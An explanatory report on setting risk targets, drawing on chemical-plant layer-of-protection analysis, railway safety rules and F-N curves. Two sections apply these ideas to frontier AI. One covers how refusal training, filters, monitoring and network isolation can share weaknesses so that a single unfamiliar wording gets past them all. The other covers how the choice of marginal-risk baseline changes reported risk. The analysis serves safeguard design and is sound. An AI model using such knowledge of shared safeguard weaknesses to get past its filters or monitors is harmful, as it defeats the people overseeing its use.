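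## Process plants: company risk criteria, layers of protection and safety integrity levels

In much of the chemical industry, the company that runs a plant sets its own target for how often a fatal accident may happen there. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, 2018) explains that IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, leaves this target to the company. Engineers then check the plant against the target by multiplying the probabilities that its safeguards fail. This calculation is correct only if one safeguard's failure does not make the next one more likely to fail.

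### How companies choose a number

Britain and the Netherlands have official criteria for the risk a plant poses to its neighbours. *Understanding and Developing Quantitative Risk Criteria*, a paper for the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, says that where no regulator has set criteria, companies need their own to treat their plants consistently. Jones and Frank (2009) report in *Choosing Appropriate Quantitative Safety Risk Criteria* that some companies copy a regulator's figures and others rely on their own judgment.

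The published figures vary widely, partly because they measure different things. According to Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, companies typically aim to keep a worker's total risk of death at new oil, gas and petrochemical plants to no more than about one to three in 10,000 a year. This is three to ten times stricter than HSE's upper limit for workers. Lewis found no common standard for accidents that kill many people. Regulators' limits differed by a factor of more than 100, and those in a small sample of companies varied about as much.

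Other targets apply to a single type of accident. Stanley and colleagues, who work for a British risk consultancy, suggest a target of one in 10,000 a year for an accident that kills one person at an existing plant, and one in 100,000 at a new plant. Both targets are ten times stricter for an accident that kills ten. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) uses one in 10 million a year for a fuel explosion that could reach the public. Targets can reasonably differ if the hazards do, but Stanley and colleagues also find that similar plants with similar hazards sometimes have targets orders of magnitude apart.

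One way to justify a target is to base it on accident rates that people already tolerate. *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Baybutt, 2012) explains that companies and regulators have traditionally based limits for workers on the death rate at work. For the public, they have typically allowed 1 per cent of the death rate outside work, because a plant's neighbours do not choose the risk.

A company can also base its risk target on what it could survive. In Lewis's example, a company with 30 plants believes it might not recover if accidents that kill ten or more people happened more than once every ten years. It divides this allowance equally among its plants, so each may have such an accident once in 300 years. This is sensible business planning, but it protects neighbours poorly. By the same reasoning, a company with only one plant could let it have such an accident every ten years,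 which would put its neighbours in 30 times as much danger.

Baybutt describes a similar problem with limits set per facility. A company whose plant has twice the permitted risk to groups of people could divide it on paper into two facilities that each comply.

### Applying a total limit to one accident

People often mistakenly apply a limit meant for all the hazards at a site to a single accident scenario. HSE's upper limit for workers, a one in 1,000 chance of death a year, covers all hazards together. If ten possible accidents each exposed the same worker to that risk, the total would be about one in 100 a year, ten times the limit. Nicholls and Smith (2020), in *Confusion over Risk Criteria*, consider it meaningless to compare a single scenario with the total limit without adjustment.

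The company should first subtract from its limit the risks that the analysis leaves out, then divide the remainder among the scenarios. Slides by the consultancy Primatech (2013) show the first step for a plant with a limit of one in 1,000 a year. Falls, vehicle accidents and other ordinary hazards kill workers at a rate of nine in 10,000 a year, which leaves one in 10,000 for fires, explosions and toxic releases. If there are ten such scenarios, the limit for each is one in 100,000. A company that applied the original limit to each scenario would be 100 times too lenient.

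Many companies divide the total risk limit by ten instead of counting the scenarios. Stanley and colleagues accept this as a rule of thumb, though they warn that it will often be wrong. At a plant with 50 serious scenarios, dividing by ten would permit five times the intended risk. Baybutt points out that a company must identify every scenario before it can count them, and by then it could add up their risks and compare the sum with the original limit.

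Companies can also set requirements that are too strict. Suppose an accident would kill the operator on shift, and six operators share the shifts equally. Each bears a sixth of the risk, so a company that compares the accident's full frequency with the limit for one person requires six times more risk reduction than the limit calls for. Stanley and colleagues have seen combinations of errors lead companies to specify very reliable and expensive safety systems for minor accidents.

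### Layer of protection analysis

The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, developed layer of protection analysis (LOPA) in the 1990s with several companies, including Dow. LOPA is a simplified form of probabilistic risk assessment that covers one scenario at a time. A safeguard's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it does not work when it is needed.

Suppose that a reactor vessel could burst if its pressure control fails. An alarm should prompt an operator to shut the reactor down, and a relief valve should open if the operator does not:

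| Step | Estimate | Frequency of reaching this point |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | 0.1 a year | 1 in 10 a year |
| Operator does not stop the reactor after the alarm | 0.1 | 1 in 100 a year |
| Relief valve does not open | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 a year |

The company's target for this accident is 5 in 10 million a year. With the existing safeguards, the frequency of the vessel bursting is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is 200 times the target, so the company decides to add an automatic shutdown. The highest failure probability the shutdown may have is the target divided by the current frequency: 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻⁴ = 0.005, or 5 failures in 1,000 demands.

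Engineers group such requirements into four bands, called safety integrity levels (SILs). The International Electrotechnical Commission defines them in IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 applies them to process plants:

| Level | Safety function needed at most once a year: chance of failure on demand | Safety function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
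|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

The shutdown therefore needs to be SIL 2. The company also has to specify the maximum failure probability of 0.005 per demand, because a SIL 2 function may fail as often as once in 100 demands, which is twice the limit for this vessel.

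Now suppose an engineer notices that the alarm gets its signal from the same controller that regulates the pressure. If the controller fails, the pressure rises and the alarm stays silent. The alarm is useless in exactly this scenario, so the analyst must remove it from the calculation:

- Frequency with only the relief valve: 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000 a year.
- Highest failure probability for the shutdown: 5 × 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻³ = 0.0005, or 5 in 10,000.

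The shutdown must therefore meet SIL 3. If the company had missed the shared controller and installed the SIL 2 shutdown, the vessel would burst ten times as often as the target allows, even though every failure probability in the original calculation was accurate. The company might find it cheaper to give the alarm its own sensor and wiring, which would restore the tenfold reduction and bring the requirement back to SIL 2.

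An alarm that is useless against one cause may still work against another. Chambers, a scientist at HSE, shows this with a petrol tank that ships fill 50 times a year. An overfill could produce a cloud of vapour that explodes. He lists five ways for it to start:

| What starts the overfill | Explosions per million years with existing safeguards | Level needed for this cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| The level gauge sticks or reads low | 3.3 | SIL 1 |
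| Operators open the valves to the wrong tank | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| Operators miscalculate the free space | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| The ship delivers too much fuel | 6.0 | SIL 1 |
| The tank's inlet valve fails to close | 0.7 | None |
| All five together | 21.9 | SIL 2 |

The tank's high-level alarm works from the gauge, so Chambers counts it as a safeguard against the three human errors but not against a faulty gauge. All the estimates include a 3 per cent chance of the still weather needed for such a cloud.

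The last row shows another easy mistake, which is to analyse each cause separately. Each cause needs at most a SIL 1 system, so an analyst who chose protection for the worst one would install SIL 1. That system would leave a total risk of about 3.7 in 10 million a year, nearly four times the target of one in 10 million. Chambers has seen many companies analyse only one cause, often because they took it from a single line of an earlier hazard study.

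### Why reliable parts are not enough

A safety level applies to everything the function needs to work. A shutdown needs a sensor to detect the danger, a controller to respond, and a valve to close. If these have failure probabilities of 0.002, 0.0005 and 0.004, the total is 0.0065, which exceeds the 0.005 limit for the reactor vessel even though each part alone is below it. HSE's *Control systems* also counts utilities, such as the electricity or compressed air that moves the valve, as part of the safety system.

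As with hidden faults in aircraft, the result also depends on how often engineers check the system. They do this with proof tests, which make the system act as if the danger were real. Suppose a shutdown valve develops a hidden fault once in 100 years on average. With a test every year, a fault goes unnoticed for about half a year, so the chance that the valve is faulty at a given moment is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. With a test every four years, the chance is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, so less frequent testing alone moves the valve from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

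Adding a second valve reduces risk less than it would if the valves always failed independently. If two such valves develop faults independently and engineers test both every year, the chance that both are faulty averages about 1 in 30,000. But the same dirt may jam both valves, or the same technician may reassemble both incorrectly. Engineers call this common-cause failure. If one fault in ten affects both valves, the chance that both are faulty rises to about 5.3 in 10,000, which is about 16 times the figure for independent faults and slightly too high to meet the requirement for the reactor vessel without its alarm.

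Other failures come from design errors, which testing the hardware may not reveal. If the designer sets a shutdown to act at too high a pressure, it can pass every test and still act too late. HSE's book *Out of control* (2003) examines 34 incidents in which control systems failed, using an analysis first published in 1995. A trade press summary, *60% of control system accidents `are waiting to happen`*, gives the primary causes:

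- Inadequate specification: 44 per cent.
- Changes after commissioning: 20 per cent.
- Design and implementation: 15 per cent.
- Operation and maintenance: 15 per cent.
- Installation and commissioning: 6 per cent.

The sample is small and old, and HSE may have chosen the incidents for their lessons. Even so, most of these failures had little to do with parts wearing out, the kind of failure that the failure probabilities describe best.

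Software errors are design errors too. As in aviation, engineers rely on careful development instead of calculating a failure rate for the program. IEC 61508 sets out methods for specifying, writing and testing software, and these methods become more demanding at higher safety integrity levels.

IEC 61511 also limits how reliable an analyst may assume an ordinary control system to be. If the system was not built to the standard, the analyst may not assume that it fails on fewer than one in ten demands, or that it fails dangerously less often than about once in 11 years, even if a detailed calculation gives a better figure.

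### What reviewers found after Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, about 250,000 litres of petrol overflowed from a storage tank at Buncefield, north of London. The vapour exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 tanks. Forty people were injured, but nobody died. *CAST Analysis of the Buncefield Incident* (Elliott, 2016) notes that people had expected an overfill to cause at most a fire in the walled area around the tank. Analysts who did not know that such an explosion was possible could not have included its consequences in their calculations.

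The tank had two protections, a level gauge and a separate switch that should have stopped the flow. Official investigators found that the gauge had stuck and the switch did not work. The switch needed a padlock to hold a lever in its working position, but nobody had fitted one because the supplier had not made the padlock's purpose clear.

Britain's regulators and the fuel industry then agreed that sites should assess their overfill protection systematically, and many used LOPA. HSE gave its laboratory 15 of the resulting studies. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven in detail and compared data from all 15. The review assessed the studies as written, without site visits, and concluded that most needed significant improvement.

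Many studies did not show that the safeguards were independent, and often the same level sensor or controller was part of more than one. At 11 of the 15 sites, both protective layers were alarms that required someone to respond. If each layer fails one time in ten, both should fail together one time in 100, but only if the failures are independent, and they are not if an operator can miss both alarms by being away from the control room.

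Companies usually took the 0.1 from the standard without showing that it suited their site, equipment or staff. Several also counted the same advantage more than once. For example, a company with few workers on site might use the low staffing to argue that nobody would be near an explosion, and then use it again to lower its estimate of the chance that an explosion would kill anyone.

One company's study contained several of these faults. It treated a failure of the level gauge as a cause of overfilling, but then counted alarms that depended on the gauge as protection. It also divided the risk by five for staff training and by two for fire alarms and emergency procedures, which Chambers and colleagues considered inappropriate. Together, these two reductions made the calculated risk ten times lower. The company described its final figure of 4.8 in 100,000 a year as approaching the broadly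 acceptable level, but it was 48 times HSE's threshold of one in a million a year. Some of the company's other estimates were too pessimistic, so the errors partly offset each other.

The data also varied far more than the sites probably did. One study estimated that events that could start an overfill happened about 12 times a year in total, while another estimated about once every 4,000 years. The sites handled different fuels and deliveries, but a roughly 50,000-fold gap suggests that the analysts were not counting the same things. Only one company tested how much its conclusion depended on uncertain inputs, and it varied only one of them.

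Despite this, most of the practical advice was good. Eleven studies recommended a new overfill system with a safety integrity level, usually one that would close the inlet valve automatically. Chambers and colleagues considered this sound given the problems they had found. The exercise seems to have been more useful for finding missing protection than for measuring risk.

The official guidance that followed relied less on each company's calculations. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (Process Safety Leadership Group, 2009) set SIL 1 as the minimum for overfill protection on large petrol tanks. The group, which included regulators and industry specialists, wanted the protection to be automatic if possible, and physically and electrically separate from the level gauge. A company could propose an alternative if separate automatic protection would create more serious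 risks elsewhere, but had to show it was equally good. The group also doubted that a system relying on an operator could be better than SIL 1.

Even after the guidance improved, Stanley and colleagues still often found simple mistakes in 2018, including credit for safeguards that did not qualify. They had also seen "lucky escapes", in which several errors cancelled out. They are consultants who earn money by correcting such studies, but HSE's reviewers, who had no such incentive, found similar problems.

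### Whether AI safeguards can count as layers

Frontier AI developers also use several safeguards at once. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users send and what the model produces, monitor for misuse, and restrict what the model can reach. If each of these four safeguards failed independently once in 100 attempts, a harmful attempt would get past all of them once in 100 million. But if a single weakness defeats all four once in 1,000 attempts, the true figure is at least one in 1,000, which is 100,000 times higher.

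Safeguards could share weaknesses. A developer may build its filter from the same model that the filter is supposed to check, or train both on the same examples of dangerous requests. An unfamiliar wording could then get past both. One team may also decide what counts as dangerous for every safeguard, in which case none of them would cover a harm the team did not think of.

Whether a safeguard is independent also depends on what starts the accident. A model's training to refuse is a safeguard when a user asks for help with a crime, but not when faulty training has made the model itself behave harmfully, because the training is then the starting event. In the same way, an alarm can't count as a layer if it relies on the controller that failed. A second copy of the same model would be a doubtful monitor for the same reason.

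Safeguards do not need to be perfectly independent if a developer can measure how often they fail together. Suppose it sends 10,000 dangerous test requests to a model and its filter, and each fails on 100 of them. If the failures were independent, multiplying the two failure rates would predict that about one request gets past both. If 60 do, adding the filter reduces the number of failures only from 100 to 60. The developer should use the measured rate of 60 in 10,000, which already accounts for the overlap.

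That figure applies only to requests like those in the test, and people who misuse AI can look for other requests that work. Someone who has beaten the first safeguard is also probably more skilled than the average attacker, so the second safeguard is more likely to fail against them.

Each layer must also be able to stop the accident by itself and in time. In the petrol tank example, Chambers allows credit for an operator's in-person level check only if the operator can stop the flow before the tank overflows. By the same rule, a monitoring team that reads a conversation the next day cannot count as a barrier against a user who needed only one answer. The team may still reduce the harm by closing the account or warning the police, but the analyst should count that as a reduction in the consequence.

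The number of demands on a safety function also matters. One in a chemical plant may go years without having to act, but a popular AI model may receive dangerous requests every day. At 1,000 a day, a filter that failed once in 100,000 requests, the lowest failure rate in the SIL 4 range, would still let through three or four a year. Most of these might cause no harm, because the user lacks the skill or equipment to go further. But the developer would have to estimate the chance of that separately, and similar estimates were among the weakest in the fuel storage studies.

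AI developers have the advantage that they can test a filter thousands of times cheaply and safely, whereas plant operators would not repeatedly overfill a petrol tank to test its shutdown. However, AI developers change their systems often, and earlier test results may no longer apply to a new version of a model or filter. Each new version is a modification after commissioning, and such modifications were the primary cause of a fifth of the control system incidents HSE analysed.

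For now, a developer could adopt the process industry's caution without multiplying together the failure probabilities of its safeguards. It could treat safeguards that share a model, training data or staff as one layer until tests show otherwise. It could also assume that any unproven safeguard reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, as IEC 61511 does for ordinary control systems. Nicholls and Smith suggest that chemical companies could require a set number of independent layers for each level of severity, without estimating each layer's reliability. That would suit AI better than a precise failure probability, although the developer would still have to show that the layers were independent.

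Stanley and colleagues consider LOPA the wrong tool, even in the chemical industry, for accidents that could kill more than ten people, and recommend a fuller risk assessment. The AI accidents that most concern regulators could kill more people than that.

Containment is probably the best candidate for a separate layer, because it can work without judging whether a request or an answer is dangerous. Running a model on a computer with no network connection stops it from sending data out whether or not the filter works. But a developer cannot isolate a model this way while selling public access to it, so this layer is mainly available during development and internal testing.

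## European railways: at least as safe as what exists

A railway that replaces its signals usually knows how safe the old ones were, so it can require the new ones to be at least as safe without deciding how much risk is acceptable in general. French engineers made this a formal rule. Engineers in German-speaking countries instead used a fixed limit based on the death rate of the age group least likely to die.

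CENELEC, the European committee for electrical standards, includes both rules alongside Britain's ALARP in EN 50126, its standard for the reliability and safety of railway equipment, but neither is compulsory. The part on safety methods, *Railway Applications* (CENELEC, 2017), puts all three in an annex for information and sets no targets of its own. In most projects the responsible authority chooses the method and the limits, according to *Zur Frage der Standortwahl von Zuglaufüberwachungseinrichtungen* (Schöbel, 2005), a Vienna dissertation on where to install equipment that monitors passing trains.

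### The French rule

The French rule is GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good". The 2017 edition of the standard calls it GAME, with *équivalent* in place of *aussi bon*. "Globally" means the comparison covers the total risk to everyone who uses the system, so a new system may be worse in one respect if it is better in others.

Suppose a city wants to replace a metro line that has drivers with a driverless one. The new line has doors along the platform edge, but no staff on the trains to lead people out of a fire. Its engineers make these invented estimates of deaths per billion passenger journeys:

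| Cause of death | Line with drivers | Driverless line |
|---|---|---|
| Falls onto the track | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Collisions and derailments | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Passengers caught in doors | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Fires and failed evacuations | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The driverless line passes, although the risk from fires more than doubles. Under GAMAB alone, the city has no reason to reduce that risk, even if better emergency exits would be cheap. The IEC (2009) partly addresses this with a separate standard for driverless urban trains, which requires measures to compensate for the absence of a driver.

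The result also depends on whether risk is measured per journey or per year. If the old line carried 100 million passengers a year and the new one attracts 200 million, expected deaths rise from 0.20 to 0.24 a year even though each journey is safer. This may still be a good outcome if the extra passengers would otherwise have gone by car.

Schöbel sees an advantage in not fixing an absolute level of risk, because the rule stays open to technical improvements. The designer can also choose how to divide the safety work between the track and the trains. But he finds that the numbers needed for the comparison are practically unobtainable. The old metro line has about one death every five years. A new line with the same traffic and twice the risk would still have about a 14 per cent chance of going five years without a death, so five years without one would be weak evidence that the new line is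 as safe as the old.

Engineers often fill the gap with assumptions. In the 1999 edition of EN 50126, a worked example on train collisions assumes that a collision kills the same share of passengers on the old and new systems. This is reasonable if the same trains run under new signals, but doubtful for a driverless line, because there is no longer a crew to help the survivors.

### The German rule

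The German rule is minimum endogenous mortality, or MEM, which Schöbel traces to a 1981 textbook on safety science by A. Kuhlmann. It limits the risk to an individual, whereas GAMAB compares the total risk to all users. It starts from what Schöbel calls the lowest natural death rate, which occurs between the ages of 5 and 15 and is almost the same in every industrial country. The derivation has two steps:

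1. The lowest death rate is about 2 in 10,000 a year.
2. One new technical system may raise it by at most 5 per cent: 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.05 = 10⁻⁵ a year, or one in 100,000.

The 5 per cent comes from an assumption that no more than about 20 technical systems endanger any one person. Each system is allowed a twentieth of the starting rate, so 20 systems at their limits would together add a risk of 2 in 10,000 a year.

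A commuter who makes 500 journeys a year on the driverless metro has a yearly risk of 500 × 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ = 6 × 10⁻⁷, which is 6 per cent of the limit. For this commuter, the limit corresponds to 20 deaths per billion journeys, ten times the rate on the old line. A driverless line with 10 deaths per billion would therefore pass MEM and fail GAMAB. If the old line had 30 deaths per billion journeys, a new line with 25 would pass GAMAB and fail MEM. A city that applied both rules would reject both of these new lines.

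The figure of 20 is the weakest part of the derivation. Schöbel thinks both the total permitted risk and its division could be called arbitrary, and points out that some groups could be worse off than others. Someone who depends on 40 systems, each at its limit, would bear twice the intended total risk. It is also unclear what counts as one system. A company that treated its trains, signals and platform doors as three systems could claim three times the permitted risk for the same metro line.

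Schöbel also objects that a fixed number cannot reflect changes in what society will accept. The rule does partly account for public feeling about disasters, because its limit becomes stricter for accidents that kill more than 100 people and falls to one in a billion a year for accidents that kill a million.

He finds it interesting that one in 100,000 a year is close to aviation's one in a billion per hour. The arithmetic is right: 10⁻⁵ divided by the 8,760 hours in a year is 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. But this calculation spreads the risk over every hour of the year, while a commuter might spend only 250 hours on the metro. The aviation figure also limits a single kind of system failure, not a person's risk of death. The similarity is therefore weak evidence for either number.

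### Three ways to show safety under EU law

Under EU Regulation 402/2013, often called the common safety method, a company that proposes a change to a railway first decides whether the change is significant for safety. If it is, the company must carry out a full risk management process, and an independent assessment body checks how the company applied it (European Union, 2013). If not, the company only has to document its reasons.

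For each hazard, the company can show that the risk is acceptable in one of three ways. van Veen (2014), in *Is it safe enough?*, a talk by a railway safety consultant, gives examples of the first two:

- **Codes of practice.** If the law prescribes how fast a train must be able to slow down and the new brakes achieve this, the risk is acceptable.
- **A reference system.** The company compares the new system with a similar one that people widely accept as safe. Builders have constructed station platforms in much the same way for more than 170 years.
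- **Explicit risk estimation.** The company calculates the risk and compares it with a criterion.

A project can combine all three. A main-line railway that wanted driverless trains could use a code of practice for the brakes, existing stations as the reference for its platforms, and a risk calculation for the software that detects obstacles.

For the calculation, the regulation originally offered one numeric criterion. If a technical system's failure could directly cause a catastrophe, the company did not have to reduce the risk further once the failure rate was no more than one per billion operating hours. Equipment makers had pushed for a common figure. *A Harmonised Risk Acceptance Criterion for Technical Systems in European Railways* (Braband, 2007), a paper from Siemens, proposed a criterion that the manufacturers' association had already formally agreed on.

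A 2015 amendment turned the criterion into a set of harmonised design targets. The European Union Agency for Railways says these should help countries recognise each other's approvals. The agency's guide to applying them is 139 pages long. While regulators were preparing the change, EBP's *Impact of the new risk acceptance criteria for technical systems* tested the proposed criteria on one Swiss and one German case and found that railways were still vague about how to use them.

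The choice of route can change how safe a system has to be. CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2015), a draft of the later standard, excludes human operators from its definition of a technical system. Replacing a driver with software therefore moves the driver's task into the technical system. Suppose drivers' mistakes cause a catastrophic collision once in 100 million hours. Under GAMAB, software that caused such collisions equally often would be acceptable, but to meet the one-in-a-billion criterion it would have to cause them only a tenth as often.

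The regulation does not set a general level of acceptable risk. Trafikstyrelsen, the Danish transport authority, explains that the regulation does not prescribe ALARP, GAMAB or any other rule, and only requires the company to set a level and apply it. Many companies use a matrix that grades risks by likelihood and severity. Van Veen warns that because each company fills in its own values, one may class a risk as unacceptable while another requires only that it be considered further.

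The EU also judges each member state's railways by their past performance. The European Commission based its first common safety targets on existing targets and performance, so that safety would not decline in any country.

### Poor, missing and drifting baselines

A GAMAB target is only as strict as the existing system is safe. The rule is based on the assumption that the public accepts the present level of safety, which Schöbel considers fair for railways because they are much safer than roads. In an industry with a bad safety record, the same rule would let companies remain just as unsafe. The US goal that reactors match the safety of competing ways of generating electricity has a similar weakness, since it is easier to meet if the competitors are dangerous.

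Some systems have no predecessor. When companies proposed magnetically levitated trains in the United States, officials had to work out which railway rules could apply to a vehicle that does not run on ordinary wheels and rails. The Federal Railroad Administration's *A Comparison of U.S. and Foreign Safety Regulations* (1992) looked for suitable rules at home and abroad, and said the agency might write new ones where none existed. The obvious alternative is to calculate the risk explicitly, but van Veen concedes that for something totally new, most of the data would be educated guesses.

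Regulators can compare self-driving cars with the human drivers they replace, but they have to decide which drivers to use. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that a credible target should be based on comparable driving conditions, not a national average, and should consider whether the cars shift risk onto pedestrians and other vulnerable people. It adds that the comparison could be limited to unimpaired drivers. Suppose human drivers have four fatal crashes per billion kilometres on all roads and two on motorways. An automated motorway system with three would beat the national average but have 50 per cent more fatal crashes per kilometre than the drivers it replaced.

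The rules for automated cars differ on this. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the UN and EU regulations both use human driving as the baseline, but only the EU regulation ties the acceptance criteria to the conditions in which the system is designed to drive.

Baselines can also drift. If each new system is safer than the last and becomes the reference for the next, the standard rises without anyone deciding that the extra safety is worth its cost. The standard can also fall, which is harder to notice. If each generation is 20 per cent more dangerous than the one before, the risk about doubles after four generations, yet each may appear to meet the standard because the accident data are too sparse to show the increase.

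### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline for AI

Frontier AI developers make a similar comparison when they assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a chosen baseline. The choice of baseline also affects capability thresholds that refer to added harm, such as Google DeepMind's.

Suppose that 1,000 unskilled people a year attempt a serious cyberattack, and that 33 would succeed with the help of a new model. The other figures are also invented:

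| Baseline | Successful attacks a year with the baseline | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines and published guides | 10 | 23 |
| The developer's previous model | 25 | 8 |
| The best rival model | 30 | 3 |

All three answers are correct, so two developers could release identical models and report marginal risks that differ by a factor of almost eight. Ziosi and colleagues criticised developers in 2026 for using inconsistent baselines. Readers cannot compare such results unless each developer states its baseline, and to work out the total risk they would also need to know the baseline's risk.

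A company can reasonably argue for using a rival's model as the baseline. If an equally dangerous model is already available to everyone, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives users of its benefits. This argument works for one company's decision but fails as a rule for the industry. If two companies each release a model that enables 33 attacks a year, each can say that it added nothing to what the other had already made possible, even though there are 23 more attacks a year than with search engines.

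A second model of equal quality may also add some risk. Suppose each company's safeguards let through 1 per cent of dangerous requests, and the failures are independent. Someone who tries both models succeeds with 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent of requests, almost twice as many as with one. The increase would be smaller if both companies' safeguards tended to fail on the same requests.

GAMAB is stricter than a marginal risk test in several ways. A new metro line replaces the old one, while a new AI model usually adds to the tools that people can misuse. GAMAB also allows no increase in total risk for the same service, whereas a marginal risk test may allow a small one. If each release were 10 per cent more dangerous than the best rival, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high after ten releases.

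The "global" part of the French rule would also be difficult for AI developers. An engineer has to list every important hazard before adding them up, and Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer that compares an old and a new model only on cyberattacks and biological weapons cannot claim that the new one is at least as safe overall.

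The biggest difference between railways and AI is how the baseline came to be accepted. Passengers and regulators have lived with railways for generations and broadly accept their safety. A rival's AI model may have been on sale for only a few weeks, and its release shows only that one company was willing to take the risk.

A regulator could stop the drift by fixing the baseline, for example at the tools available before a chosen date. This would show how much risk the industry had added in total. But it would become less useful for judging a single release, because the new model's figure would include harm that existing models already make possible. Developers could report two figures, one against the fixed baseline and one against the best model now available, and an outside assessor could check both, as happens with European railways.

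## Limits on accidents that kill many people

The French railway rule compares total deaths, so one fire that kills 100 passengers counts the same as 100 separate fatal falls onto the track. Many regulators of chemical sites want a separate limit on accidents that kill many people. They usually draw it as a line on an F-N curve, a graph of how often accidents kill N or more people.

### Building the curve

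Suppose a chemical site has five possible accidents, with these invented figures:

| Accident | Deaths | Times per million years | Accidents with at least this many deaths, per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump fire | 1 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Road tanker fire | 5 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Explosion | 20 | 160 | 200 |
| Toxic release over fields | 100 | 30 | 40 |
| Toxic release over the town | 400 | 10 | 10 |

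The analyst lists the accidents in order of deaths and adds up the frequencies, starting with the deadliest. Accidents that kill at least 100 people happen 30 + 10 = 40 times per million years, and those that kill at least 20 happen 160 + 40 = 200 times. Plotting the last column against the number of deaths gives the F-N curve, which falls in steps. No accident in the list kills between 21 and 99 people, so accidents with 50 or more deaths also happen 40 times per million years. Both axes normally have logarithmic scales, on which equally spaced marks differ by a factor of ten.

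Adding the frequencies stops an analyst from making a risk look smaller by dividing it into separate scenarios. If she split the release over the town into ten wind directions, each with a frequency of one per million years, the total on the curve would still be ten per million years.

### From Farmer's line to Canvey Island

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by the frequency and size of their possible accidents. According to the NRC, he measured size by the amount of radioactive iodine released, not by deaths. *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety* (Beattie, 1975) calculated the highest risk to any one person from a reactor assumed to meet Farmer's limit line for accident frequency and size.

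Some engineers compared each accident sequence with the line separately. A reactor with hundreds of sequences just below the line would pass, however large their combined risk. An F-N curve avoids this problem because it is cumulative.

Britain's limit comes from a decision about Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live around several industrial installations. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers decided that after improvements the risk was just tolerable. HSE based a general criterion on that decision. Under this criterion, the risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if an accident that kills 50 or more people is likely to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The invented site above is well within this limit, with one such accident every 25,000 years.

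The number therefore reflects what politicians would tolerate in one place. HSE is more cautious about new housing beside a chemical plant, because refusing planning permission costs much less than making an existing plant safer. It also warns that the criterion may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. It defends F-N curves as a tool that has proved helpful "in the absence of much else".

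HSE's 2001 document gave only that one point. Nicholls and Smith explain that later guidance for chemical sites extended it into a line covering accidents that kill 1 to 1,000 people. Risks below a second line, set at a hundredth of the frequency, are considered broadly acceptable.

### What the slope means

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual formula for such a line as F = C/N^α. On logarithmic axes the line is straight, with a height set by C and a slope of −α.

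The British line has a slope of minus one. Its constant C is 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, so it allows accidents with ten or more deaths once in 1,000 years and accidents with 1,000 or more deaths once in 100,000 years. Høj notes in *F-N Criterion lines* that frequency times deaths is the same everywhere on a line of this slope. With a slope of minus two, an accident with ten times as many deaths must be 100 times rarer.

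The Netherlands uses a slope of minus two. *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, gives the criterion as 10⁻³/N² a year for each site. The thesis adds that officials first developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas, then applied it to all major hazard sites. A filling station and a chemical complex therefore have the same limit, though they differ greatly in size and in what they produce.

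A criterion can also have a vertical cut-off, which sets a maximum number of deaths however rare the accident is. Hong Kong's planning guidelines for hazardous installations combine a slope of minus one with a cut-off at 1,000 deaths, while the Dutch criterion has no cut-off.

The next table compares the three largest accidents at the invented site with the British line, a steeper line through the same British point, and the Dutch line. All figures are per million years:

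| Deaths, at least | The site | British line | Slope of minus two through the British point | Dutch line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 500 | 1,250 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 40 | 100 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 400 | 10 | 25 | 3.1 | 0.006 |

The site meets the British line but would fail the steeper one because of the release over the town. The steeper line is more lenient than the British one below 50 deaths, so changing only the slope would relax the limit on smaller accidents. The site's accident frequency is 80 times the Dutch limit at 20 deaths and 1,600 times the limit at 400.

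Despite this large gap, Ale (2005), in *Tolerable or Acceptable*, was surprised to find that land use and levels of risk were very similar in the two countries. He explains that a criterion's practical meaning depends on the law and history behind it, so even identical numbers may mean different things.

### Early American choices

In its 1980 proposal, the NRC's advisory committee, the ACRS, raised the number of early deaths in an accident to the power of 1.2 to give reactor owners a reason to reduce the potential for catastrophe. An accident that caused 100 early deaths would count as about 251 deaths, and one that caused 1,000 would count as about 3,980. Cancer deaths that came years later would count once each.

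General Atomic, the reactor company, proposed two alternative limit lines for cancer deaths. At a frequency of one in 10,000 per reactor-year, the limit was 100 deaths on the "balanced" line and 0.1 on the "emphasized" line. The balanced line matches the British one at that point, since 100 × 1/10,000 is also 0.01. General Atomic gave its separate line for property damage a slope of minus one because it thought commercial risks with equal expected losses should be treated equally.

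### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

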